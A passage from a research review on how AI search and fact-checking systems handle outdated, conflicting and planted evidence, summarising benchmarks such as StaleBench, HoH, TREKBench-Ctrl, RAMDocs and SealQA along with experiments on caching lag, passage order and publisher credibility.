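In the pooled frozen runs, 6.4 percent of answers based only on snippets were stale (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3 percent of answers that cited a page the model had opened (8 of 632). Part of this gap may reflect differences between the models rather than an effect of opening pages. The models differ greatly in how often they open pages, and qwen3-8b, which did so least, is also the smallest.

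The subject of a fact mattered as much as whether the model read beyond the search snippets. Among the open models, sports answers based only on snippets were stale 20.2 percent of the time, compared with roughly 3 percent outside sports. These sports answers account for at least 53 of the 87 stale cases. The content of the snippets may explain the difference. For sports, the snippets contained the new club for 72 percent of the facts and the old club for 70 percent, so a model that read only the snippets often had both names to choose from. For drug labels, they contained the new clause for 8 percent of the facts and never the old one.

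Outdated answers often came with a link that would have corrected them. When a model gave an outdated answer to an open question and cited a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A reader who suspects an answer is out of date should therefore open the link, which the model may not have done.

Walters and colleagues also gave the models short fact sheets with one stale line among true ones, a task close to checking a longer text. GLM-5.3-Flash missed the stale line in 1.9 percent of the sheets and qwen3-8b in 33.1 percent. Even when the prompt asked for sources, gpt-oss-120b failed to flag the stale line in 29 of 44 cases.

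### Putting the page in the prompt

If models make these errors because they don't open pages, giving them the relevant page should fix the problem. An experiment tested this on 50 claims that named an athlete's former club as the current one. The table shows how often each model endorsed the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty or unusable.

| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
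|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Frozen list of results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

With the page, gemma-4-31b no longer failed. In all 14 of its failures with the list, it had not opened a page, the one step needed to reach the correct evidence. Its earlier errors make it unlikely that it was simply rejecting every claim.

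By contrast, qwen3-8b did worse on outdated claims with search. It endorsed one without evidence and 16 with the list of search results, so it most likely picked up the old clubs from the snippets. Even with the right page in the prompt, it endorsed eight. Search can thus introduce an outdated belief that the model didn't have, and this isn't visible in an average gain of 27 points on all claims.

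The position of the question also seems to matter. During a search, the question comes first and long pages follow it. When the researchers repeated the full prompt after each opened page, the models corrected 41 of 157 fact sheets they had previously failed. The rerun covered only earlier failures, so chance may account for some of the corrections.

### Inside the model

Walters and colleagues examined three open models layer by layer to see why a model might keep an outdated answer even when given a page with the correct one. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises the hidden states. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the hidden states at any layer into scores for possible next words, as if the model had to answer at that point. They also used a related tool, the Jacobian lens.

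They wrote two prompts for each athlete. Both state the old club as a known fact and ask for the current club, but only one includes the athlete's up-to-date Wikipedia page. The effect of the page on each club is then a simple difference:

Δnew = score(new club, with page) − score(new club, without page)

Δold = score(old club, with page) − score(old club, without page)

If the page works as it should, it raises the new answer's score (Δnew is positive) and lowers the old answer's score (Δold is negative). For example, the footballer Anthony Gordon moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. At layer 35 of qwen3-8b, a late layer, the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, a total shift of 21.55 in Barcelona's favor, and the model answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

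When a model failed to update its answer, the page still raised the new club's score, though by less than in the successes. It lowered the old club's score by much less. For gemma-4-31b, the average change in the old club's score (Δold) across the upper third of the layers was −21.19 when the model updated its answer and −0.48 when it didn't. In the failures of qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the new club ranked ahead of the old one partway through the upper layers, but the old club overtook it near the end. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

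So the page affects the model's internal state even when the answer doesn't reflect it. The readouts show this pattern but not its cause, because the researchers didn't alter any layer to see whether the answer would change. The readouts also cover only sports and few failures, just nine for gemma-4-31b.

The prompt also states the old club, so the model may give the old name because it remembers it or because it has just read it. Without a record of the model's prior, like the one Sun and colleagues made, these failures do not clearly show memory overriding newer evidence.

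### When the model decides whether to search

Luna searched every time, but other commercial models sometimes skip the search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; later updated with experiments from August 2026) tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs. Most of the questions were about who holds a post. The models could search up to twice, but the prompt did not tell them to. They searched for 87.5 to 93.9 percent of the questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

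Overall accuracy was 60.8 to 71.4 percent, and skipped searches explain a minority of the errors. GPT-5-mini got 31.6 percent of the questions wrong, including the 12.5 percent it didn't search for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 33.8 percent wrong, including about 6 percent it didn't search for. Human annotators traced most of the other failures to poorly worded queries or to outdated and weak sources. In at most 16 percent, the model found good evidence but misused it. For example, a model asked for the latest Summer Olympics retrieved a list of host cities and answered Tokyo instead of Paris.

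These scores are far below Luna's 93.5 percent on open questions, but the tests differ. Kale's models were older, could search only twice and lost the point if they abstained. The prompts in *Retrieved but Not Read* also state the current date, whereas Kale's models received only the question and brief instructions. A date is easy to add and may make a model more likely to treat its knowledge as outdated.

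Kale also tried a simpler setup in which the model doesn't decide whether to search. A program sends a query to Google for every question, and the model summarises the titles and snippets of the top two results, then answers from that summary. Accuracy rose to between 85.3 and 90.9 percent, 19 to 25 points higher than with the models' own search. Skipped searches could account for at most 12.5 of those points, so the rest must have come from better queries or better results from Google. Both changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The results support making the first search compulsory and suggest that snippets from a good search are often enough to answer questions about office-holders.

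Access to search also made the models overconfident. On 783 questions about older facts that had not changed, search improved accuracy but widened the gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy. For GPT-5-mini, the average gap grew from 0.10 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A checker that uses the verifier's confidence to decide which verdicts need human review would therefore miss many of the wrong ones.

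### Facts that change every week

Some facts change every few years, such as who holds an office, and others several times a week, such as a basketball player's career points. *DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025) used questions generated from one week of edits to the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages in January 2025. The questions asked for the values on the day after that week ended. The open model Qwen2.5-72B answered 13.9 percent correctly from memory, 28.6 percent with search snippets, and 49.2 percent with the full text of the pages. Sorting passages by relevance to the question added two more percentage points.

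Snippets helped much less here than in Kale's test, perhaps because a snippet is less likely to contain an exact, current figure. Even with the best arrangement, the model's answers contained the correct value for only 30.2 percent of the facts that kept changing, compared with 69.3 percent of the facts that settled after the week in question. Qwen2.5-72B is old by now and newer models would surely score higher, but this gap is a reason not to apply results about chief executives to prices or running totals.

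Adding the date to the search query lowered accuracy from 51.3 to 41.6 percent, and favouring pages last modified shortly before that date lowered it to 36.6 percent. Cheng and Dou point out that the date a page was modified is not the date its information was valid, so a page edited yesterday can still contain last month's total, and that many pages don't give a date. *DailyQA* can't show how many of the remaining errors came from pages with outdated values, because it scores the final answer without checking whether any retrieved page yet contained the new value.

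## Studies of outdated sources

Outdated evidence can enter a checker at several points between an event and the text that the verifier reads. The table shows these points for an example in which India has passed China in population and the checker then receives a claim about the most populous country.

| Where the problem arises | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Nobody has written up the change | No page names India yet |
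| Nobody has updated the page | A country profile still ranks China first |
| The search service reads an old copy | The profile now names India, but the service stored it last month |
| The new page ranks too low | A 2019 article about China comes ahead of the profile |
| The claim has no date | "China is the most populous country" matches the 2019 article, which was correct when published |

If the cause is ranking or a missing date, current evidence is already online and a better search could find it.

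### How quickly sources register a change

Wikipedia can cover major events within minutes. Fetahu, Anand and Anand (2015), in *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?*, cite earlier research showing that the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake had an article on Japanese Wikipedia six minutes later and on English Wikipedia in under an hour. They compared English Wikipedia with the New York Times for 2001 to 2007. Events usually got a page soon after the newspaper reported them, but many people and organisations did not get one for months or longer. Wikipedia was new in those years, so these delays are a poor guide to current ones.

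Less prominent events can go much longer without a Wikipedia article. *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia* (2016) examined articles on 37 incidents in which African Americans died. Twelve of the articles appeared at least 100 days after the event, and the longest delay was 1,133 days. News claims may similarly lack a fact-check at first, and some auditors have questioned chatbots before and after one appeared.

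Editors are often quick to update pages that already exist. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of gaps in Wikidata, reports that for the average subject, Wikipedia editors begin changing a biography on the day the person dies. Obscure facts get less attention. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited test questions built from little-known Wikidata records and found that about 75 percent of those about headquarters were stale. Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although Roku moved to San Jose in 2019.

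Wikipedia's language editions can give different values for the same fact. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) cites the height of Mount Everest, listed as 8,849 metres in the English edition and 8,848 in another. A checker that searches in several languages may therefore collect older values along with newer ones.

AI search services add a further delay by reusing stored copies of pages. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured this delay between September and November 2026 in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. They set up two websites, put random codes in the pages and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about one code at a time. If a model gave a second code correctly and the site's log showed no new visit, the service must have kept a copy.

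After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for about 30 minutes to a day or more. The services largely ignored the standard instruction on how long they may reuse a stored copy, and their answers did not show the copy's age. They also stored failures, so a page that once failed to load could stay out of answers after its owner fixed it.

Chen and colleagues gave the models each page's address, so their figures leave out the time a search engine takes to discover a change. Measurements of that time are scarce. Walters and colleagues had to add the correct page to some lists of search results, but the engine may have already indexed those pages and ranked them lower. In their search results, the snippets still contained the outdated value for 8 of 13 facts about senior company officers, and for 23 of 43 people who had died, a snippet still described them in the present tense.

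### What a given lag costs

Suppose that a fact changes every 730 days on average and is equally likely to change on any day. The chance that it stays the same for one day is 1 − 1/730. For L days in a row, the chance is (1 − 1/730)^L, which is very close to exp(−L/730). The chance that it changed at least once in the last L days is therefore

P(changed) = 1 − exp(−L / 730)

This gives a risk of 34 percent for a model 300 days past its cutoff and 1.4 percent for a source 10 days behind. If the verifier finds the source and follows it, the risk depends on the source's lag instead of the model's age, and in this case search cuts the risk about 25-fold. Without search, the risk for GPT-5, now about 800 days past its reported cutoff, is 67 percent.

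The benefit depends on how often the fact changes:

| Average time between changes | Model 300 days past its cutoff | Source 10 days behind | Source 1 day behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | nearly 100% | 76% | 13% |
| 730 days | 34% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 3,650 days | 7.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Sources also differ in how far behind they are. If 95 of 100 pages are one day behind and the other five are seven years behind, about 5 percent of facts that typically last two years will be out of date. Nearly all of these will be on the five oldest pages, so updating the other 95 faster would hardly help.

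The formula assumes a constant rate of change, which is wrong for many facts. Elections and quarterly results follow a calendar, so the risk is close to zero for long stretches and then jumps. The assumption is least accurate for breaking news, because people often check a claim just after something has changed. The figure of 1.4 percent applies only to a day chosen at random. If a source is ten days behind and half of all checks on a fact come within ten days of a change, at least half of all checks will use outdated information.

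*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) fits the same kind of curve to web pages refetched after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after seven days. For each type of question, it estimates a half-life, the time after which a stored page is as likely as not to have changed. The estimates were 3 hours for fast-changing subjects, 15 hours for medium ones, 16 days for slow ones and 22 days for "timeless" ones.

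Pages about timeless facts can change every three weeks for reasons unrelated to the facts, such as a new banner or view count. A language model judged 396 of the changes and classed only 34.3 percent as affecting whether the answer was correct. The rate at which pages change therefore overstates how often facts change.

The estimates are still useful for deciding when a stored result is too old to reuse. In a simulation with results a day old, Mansoor and colleagues found that 3.3 percent of the results their system reused were based on a page that had changed, compared with 14.9 percent for a system with a fixed expiry time for each type of question.

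### Answer keys and passages that have aged

A benchmark's answer key is a source that usually nobody updates. Jiang and colleagues measured how outdated five popular benchmarks were as of 19 July 2025. They used a model to identify time-sensitive questions, searched the web for current answers and counted how often these differed from the key. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

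| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated among these | Outdated among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Only a small share of each benchmark's questions have outdated answers, but these make up a large share of the time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17 to 24 percent of the time-sensitive questions.

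The figure for outdated answers in BoolQ is probably too high. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the search result on 77.8 percent of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. They matched the search result but not the benchmark's answer key on 17.1 percent, so they matched both on 60.7 percent. The key and the search result should then agree on at least 60.7 percent of the questions, which leaves at most 39.3 percent where the key could be outdated. The figures for the other four benchmarks pass this check.

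The search could also return outdated answers. It started with Wikipedia and then ran up to 15 Google searches per question. Annotators reviewed 105 of the answers, and 89.5 percent matched the retrieved evidence. But that evidence could itself be outdated, and the instructions let the model accept evidence that was "not the most recent". If the search returned the same old value as the answer key, the study would have missed the change. Only 22.3 percent of the answers came from Wikipedia, so a checker limited to Wikipedia would probably lack evidence for many changing facts.

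Old text also affects models that have learned the current answer. BoolQ's old passages shifted two other models towards outdated answers even more than they shifted Qwen2.5-7B. The gap between current and outdated answers fell from +4.44 to −14.89 points for GPT-4o-mini and from +4.89 to −15.78 for Ministral-8B. Llama-2 was the only one of the eight models whose answers barely shifted. BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that answers from the passage is arguably doing the task correctly. But the prompt did not date the passage, and a checker that passes an undated page to its verifier creates much the same situation.

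### When old and new versions are both available

A search has no basis for ranking the current version of a fact above an outdated one if the question matches both equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that had changed, storing each version as a short statement. For example, one statement gives the cyclist Peter Sagan's former team and another gives his later team. The question asks which team Sagan rides for now, naming the rider but neither team.

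On 468 test questions, a search by meaning ranked an outdated statement first 53.0 percent of the time, and a keyword search did so 59.2 percent of the time. The facts had 2.1 values on average, so choosing at random would have done about as well. Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current statement first 92.5 percent of the time, but 97.4 percent of the top-five lists still contained both the current and outdated statements. One of the two models that answered from these lists did worse when the results were sorted. The test uses short statements to represent an AI agent's stored notes, and web pages offer more clues to their age.

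In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with full articles. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used a model to find sentences in which a fact had changed. For each change, a language model wrote a question with a current and an outdated answer, for a total of 96,124 questions. A mock search engine then searched a collection of both old and current versions of the articles.

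When the search ignored dates, the top five results included a current document for 87.1 percent of questions and an outdated one for 88.4 percent. Ranking older documents lower cut the outdated share to 49.5 percent but also cut the current share to 70.2 percent. Old documents can still be correct, so ranking them lower removes some of the evidence a checker needs. These rates are specific to a collection stocked with old versions of documents, and outdated pages on the real web vary more in wording and origin.

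Ouyang and colleagues then measured how one outdated passage affects the model's answer. In every row of the table, the model received four passages, one of which contained the current answer. Each cell gives the share of right answers, followed by the share of wrong ones. In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.

| The other three passages | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
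|---|---|---|---|
| Three irrelevant | 92.7% / 4.6% | 88.4% / 5.2% | 76.2% / 4.1% |
| One outdated, two irrelevant, sorted by relevance | 80.8% / 14.6% | 68.5% / 19.4% | 53.7% / 19.9% |
| The same, newest first | 88.0% / 9.4% | 68.7% / 24.3% | 40.8% / 35.9% |
| The same, oldest first | 74.4% / 20.1% | 64.2% / 22.6% | 61.7% / 13.4% |

Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one tripled the largest model's wrong answers and raised the smaller models' even more. This happened even though the prompt gave the current date and each document's last modification date, and included an instruction to prefer the newest information. Putting the newest passage first helped Llama 70B but badly hurt Qwen, so a developer would have to test the passage order on their own verifier. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle outdated passages better.

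A fact checker with outdated sources may do more harm than one that finds nothing and abstains. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages, but were more likely to say that they didn't know when it found nothing useful.

### Adding dates to claims and evidence

*PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) addresses undated claims. Its checker attaches a time period to each claim before searching. It keeps any date in the claim, converts phrases such as "three years ago" into dates, and uses the date of the check if the claim has no time reference. It also adds a short description of each person or thing named, so that the search finds the right one. The verifier should accept a claim only if the evidence covers the whole period.

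One test claim, with an assumed date of 26 July 2023, was that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors. Official figures gave 93 reactors in August 2023 and 94 in April 2024. The search returned both numbers, and the checker, given the assumed date, relied on the 2023 figure and rejected the claim. Without the date, the checker could easily have relied on the later figure and accepted a claim that was false for 2023.

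Across five test sets, removing the period lowered GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 76.0 to 74.1 percent. This was the largest drop from removing any single component, though removing the step that selects credible websites lowered accuracy by nearly as much (1.6 points). The drop was larger on FacTool-QA, a set of questions with ChatGPT's answers, where accuracy fell from 81.1 to 77.3 percent. None of the sets consists mainly of facts that have changed, so the average probably understates how much a period helps with such facts.

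The same limit applies to Zhuang's check on whether results last, which repeated one test after two months and found that accuracy changed by no more than 0.5 points. Earlier research found that only 30 percent of links overlap when the same searches are run two months apart. Stable claims can still be verified despite this turnover because many pages support them, but a recently changed fact may depend on one or two new pages.

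*CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) adds dates to the evidence. Its checker first lists the original sources that could settle a claim, such as official records. It then queries Google's AI Mode for dated information about both the time of the claim and the present, which returns a summary in date order.

They used this evidence to look for outdated labels in existing test sets. When three models all disagreed with a label after reading the new evidence, they compared that evidence with the original. They removed claims whose original evidence they judged outdated or lacking context: 57 of 500 in AVeriTeC, 73 of 733 in CoverBench and 245 of 5,000 in FACTors.

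With the test sets' own evidence, accuracy on AVeriTeC then rose from 78.0 to 88.0 percent. This rise could have happened without any improvement in the checker, since removing 57 wrong verdicts would change the score from 390 correct out of 500 to 390 out of 443. Switching to the dated evidence raised accuracy by a further 1.4 points on AVeriTeC, 1.9 on CoverBench and 0.5 on FACTors.

Even these small gains can't be attributed to date order alone, because the switch also brought in new sources and a different summary. The removal also favoured the new evidence, because it discarded claims on which all three models had disagreed with the label after reading that evidence.

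Ordering by date also requires reliable dates. Besides the problem with modification dates that Cheng and Dou point out, publishers can put new dates on old pages, and a page can give several dates. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which compares the pages that AI answer engines and Google return, searches a page's code and visible text for a date. It prefers the publication date to the modification date and marks the page "undated" if it finds neither.

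Newer evidence can also mislead a checker when the claim is about the past. The test set labels as true a claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" masks don't protect the public from the coronavirus, and Eldifrawi and colleagues treat that label as outdated. After reading a 2021 source that described how officials later reversed their advice, all three models called the claim false. But the reversal doesn't change what the Surgeon General had said earlier, so the old label appears to be right. A checker has to establish which period a claim refers to before it can tell whether newer evidence should override older evidence.

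## Experiments with contradictory sources

Two pages can contradict each other because one is older, because they answer slightly different questions, because one is unreliable, or because the matter is in dispute. A checker that always trusts the newest page handles only contradictions caused by age. The table applies that rule to pages a checker might find for the claim that India is the most populous country.

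| Why the pages disagree | What a checker might find | Result of trusting the newest page |
|---|---|---|
| One is older | A 2019 article names China | Right, because newer pages name India |
| One answers another question | A page from this month names China as the most populous country in East Asia | Wrong, because the page is accurate but beside the point |
| One is unreliable | A website reposts the 2019 article under today's date | Wrong, because the date is false |
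| The matter is disputed | In April 2023, one estimate puts India ahead and another China | Arbitrary, because a later estimate need not be a better one |

### What real search results disagree about

In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) classified 458 questions, some from FreshQA, by whether and why their Google results disagreed. Each question had about nine results. Two annotators read the relevant passages and a third reviewed their decisions. The results agreed for 161 questions, gave different but compatible answers for 115, and reflected conflicting opinions or research findings for another 115. Outdated pages caused the conflict for 62 questions and misinformation for only five. Cattan and colleagues suspect that misinformation is rare because search engines rank poor pages lower. They chose questions from collections likely to provoke conflicts, so these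 shares don't apply to ordinary searches.

Some contradictions disappear when the reader sees more of the page. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. A checker that reads only snippets, as VeriScore does, would wrongly treat the dates as conflicting.

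Cattan and colleagues also defined the right response to each kind of disagreement. A model should give the newest answer when the others are outdated, ignore misinformation, combine compatible answers, and describe a dispute neutrally. Another model judged whether responses met these standards, and it agreed with human judges on 89 percent of a sample of 100 responses. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded correctly.

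| Kind of disagreement | Plain prompt | Model names the kind first | Model is told the correct kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated page or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With a plain prompt, Gemini often gave only one side of a dispute or leaned heavily towards it. When it first had to name the kind of disagreement, its score on disputes doubled, but its score on outdated pages improved little. Telling it the correct kind fixed only about four more of the outdated and misinformation cases. A common error in these cases was to hedge by listing old and new values together. Such an answer can still contain the correct value, so these scores probably understate how often a checker would reach the right verdict.

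### Planting more than outdated pages

In many tests, a model can succeed by choosing the newest document. Hu and colleagues examined two such tests, including Ouyang and colleagues' HoH, and found that nearly all the documents supporting a wrong answer were older than those supporting the correct one. After tracing errors in live searches mainly to conflicting evidence, they built TREKBench-Ctrl to remove this shortcut.

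TREKBench-Ctrl has 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Each comes with a fixed set of documents containing the gold evidence and up to 20 distractors, so every model reads the same text. One question concerns the most wins of the Album of the Year award, and its distractors illustrate the four types:

| Distractor | How the researchers obtained it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | A real page from before the change | Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins, as they were until February 2024 |
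| Off-target | A real page, preferably newer than the gold evidence, that answers a similar question | Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists |
| Republished | An outdated page with a false new date | The same tie, in a page dated 2026 |
| Fabricated | A gold page in which a model changed the answer | John Hanes holds the record with six wins |

The experiments used three models, none of which could search for more pages. The "natural mix" below contains up to ten outdated and ten off-target pages. The "adversarial mix" contains up to ten of those pages, five republished pages, and five fabricated pages.

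| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With the natural mix | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With the adversarial mix | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| Adversarial mix, source addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages lowered each model's score by six or seven points. Replacing half of them with off-target pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by another nine points but Qwen's by only two, or about three questions. The evidence that off-target pages do more harm than outdated ones therefore comes mainly from one model, and even for that model the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 16.7 points.

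The adversarial pages clearly lowered all three models' accuracy, even though the republished and fabricated pages carried invented addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". The number of documents is unlikely to have caused the drop. When Hu and colleagues varied the number of outdated pages from 5 to 20 on 64 of the questions, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy did not change significantly.

The prompt may account for part of the fall. It instructed the models to find the latest value that still held and to order the values by document date, but it did not mention reliability. A model that followed these instructions would tend to favour an old claim with a false recent date, so the test partly measures the harm done by telling a model to trust the newest page.

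Hu and colleagues then swapped labels between the gold evidence and the distractors without changing the text. Swapping dates between the gold evidence and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping web domains between the gold evidence and adversarial pages lowered it by 23.6. They conclude that models rely more on surface signals than on content when assessing evidence. The experiment shows how much false labels can reduce accuracy, but relying on labels is not in itself a mistake. A careful reader would also distrust a page from "totally-real-news.info", and a page's date is sometimes the only clue to its age.

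The experiments also tested three ways of preparing the documents before the model answered. Neither ranking them by relevance and date nor extracting each document's answer for comparison helped against the adversarial mix with addresses visible. Filtering, in which the model first chooses which documents to keep and then answers from those alone, helped two models. It raised accuracy on the adversarial mix from 43.1 to 57.6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 43.1 to 59.0 percent for Qwen. With addresses hidden, both reached 43.1 percent. On the natural mix, filtering lowered both models' accuracy by about three points. The filtering prompt also included an instruction to remove untrustworthy information, which alone might have produced some of the gain.

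Filtering appeared to hurt GLM, whose accuracy on the adversarial mix fell from 34.8 to 19.8 percent. Nearly all of the loss came from questions from one source, SealQA, where its accuracy fell from 16.7 to 1.6 percent. The paper's appendix reports an overall accuracy of 41.4 percent for the same test, which matches the published breakdown only if the wrong SealQA answers are left out. The drop may therefore reflect unusable replies or a scoring problem, so it is weak evidence that filtering misleads GLM.

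The adversarial results are best read as a stress test, because up to half of the distractors were deliberately deceptive, whereas Cattan and colleagues found misinformation in the search results for only five of 458 questions. Two annotators could identify the right answer to all of the 30 TREKBench-Ctrl questions they checked, but Hu and colleagues can't rule out that the planted pages made some other questions unanswerable.

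### Sources of unequal credibility

Information about the publisher could help a checker choose between pages when one is unreliable. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the CONFACT dataset. One claim to be checked was that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The search results included conflicting reports from the BBC and Mehr News Agency, which the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check flags as untrustworthy.

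Ge and colleagues began with 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated clearly true or false. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, collected the top ten Google results and had GPT-4 label each page as supporting or refuting the claim. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these.

Plain accuracy is misleading here because most of the 611 claims are false, and answering "no" every time would score 79.5 percent. Llama-3.1 scored only 71.4 percent when it answered directly from the retrieved passages. Taking a majority vote across passages scored 79.9 percent, but its macro F1 was only 46.0 because it answered "no" to nearly every claim.

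The next table gives macro F1 scores for the 611 claims, with publisher information from Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Use of publisher information | Llama-3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove pages from low-rated publishers | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Rank passages partly by credibility | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Show a description of the publisher beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

For the ranking method, the score of a passage is

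s = s_rel + β × s_cred

where s_rel measures its relevance to the question, s_cred the credibility of its publisher, and β how much credibility counts. Raising β can move a respected newspaper's passing mention above a small website's detailed evidence. Ge and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the method lowered scores. They also warn that removing pages from poor sources can take away material the model needs to recognise a false claim.

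Describing the publisher beside the passage leaves the decision to the model and works better, but the gain is only about two points. Ge and colleagues mention a ten-point improvement in F1 for Llama-3.1, but their comparisons that change only the publisher information show a gain of at most about four. Asking Llama-3.1 to write out its reasoning, without any publisher information, raised its score to 68.5. These are older models, and a newer one might make more use of the descriptions.

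People find credibility hard to judge too. Of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable, the annotators rated 69.8 percent as trustworthy. In a small trial with 20 claims, four researchers were correct about half the time, with or without publisher information, and often answered "unsure".

Publisher ratings also don't show when a trustworthy page is out of date. GPT-5.6 Luna's outdated source on PayPal's chief executive was PayPal's own website. Suppose a 2019 United Nations table lists China as the most populous country, and a checker treats the table as 95 percent reliable. That gives odds of 19 to 1 for China. If two current pages naming India are independent and each 80 percent reliable, their combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 for India. The checker would still choose China, because its calculation doesn't include dates.

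### When one side has more pages

A checker may also count the pages that support each answer, which fails if many of them repeat the same error. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 questions about names shared by several people or things, in which the number of documents supporting each answer varies. One question is when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and the computer scientist in 1956, so both years are correct, but a planted document gives 1998.

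Each question comes with 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A reply counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and none of the planted false answers. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6 percent, GPT-4o-mini 25.0 percent and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6 percent.

Wang and colleagues then varied the balance of documents on sets of 200 questions with two valid answers. Llama's score fell by up to 8 percent when one answer kept a single supporting document and the other went from one to three. Adding up to three documents with the same kind of false answer cut the score by 46 percent. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in SAGE. RAMDocs tests invented errors instead of old facts, but a checker that receives one current page and three old ones faces a similar imbalance.

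To keep the majority of documents from outweighing a single good one, Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model, which answered from it. Another model call then compared the answers and wrote a summary, which the copies could use to revise their answers, for up to three rounds. This raised scores on RAMDocs by only 1.8 to 5.8 points and required many more model calls.

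The strict scoring makes RAMDocs harder than checking most claims. A claim that names "the basketball player Michael Jordan" has only one correct birth year. Checkers that add a short description of each person before searching, as PASS-FC does, should avoid many of these conflicts.

### Questions chosen because search misleads

In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for which an ordinary search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. The larger set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions. It includes the 111 questions of Seal-0, which the researchers kept only if several models, including GPT-4.1, failed on all of 10 to 15 attempts. Those models therefore score zero on Seal-0 by design, and this score does not estimate how often search fails in ordinary use.

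| Model | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search | Seal-0, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 1.8% |
| o3 | not tested | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% | 43.2% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Seal-Hard halved when it received Google results through the method that Vu and colleagues introduced with FreshQA. Its score on fast-changing facts rose from 6.2 to 7.8 percent, but its score on facts that never change fell from 32.9 to 15.2 percent. The model evidently followed misleading search results on questions it could have answered from memory.

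Conflicting results, which give the model a chance to find the right page, were less harmful than results with no correct answer. With search, o3 answered 34.7 percent of the questions correctly when the annotators expected a mix of right and misleading pages, and 30.0 percent when they expected only unhelpful ones.

Contradictory sources are only part of the difficulty. When Pham and colleagues supplied just the gold documents, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0 percent of the questions correctly. Many of the questions require counting, reading a chart or combining several facts. Five researchers who tried 50 of them averaged 38.8 percent with free use of Google and 50.4 percent when given five chosen pages, one right and four conflicting or misleading.

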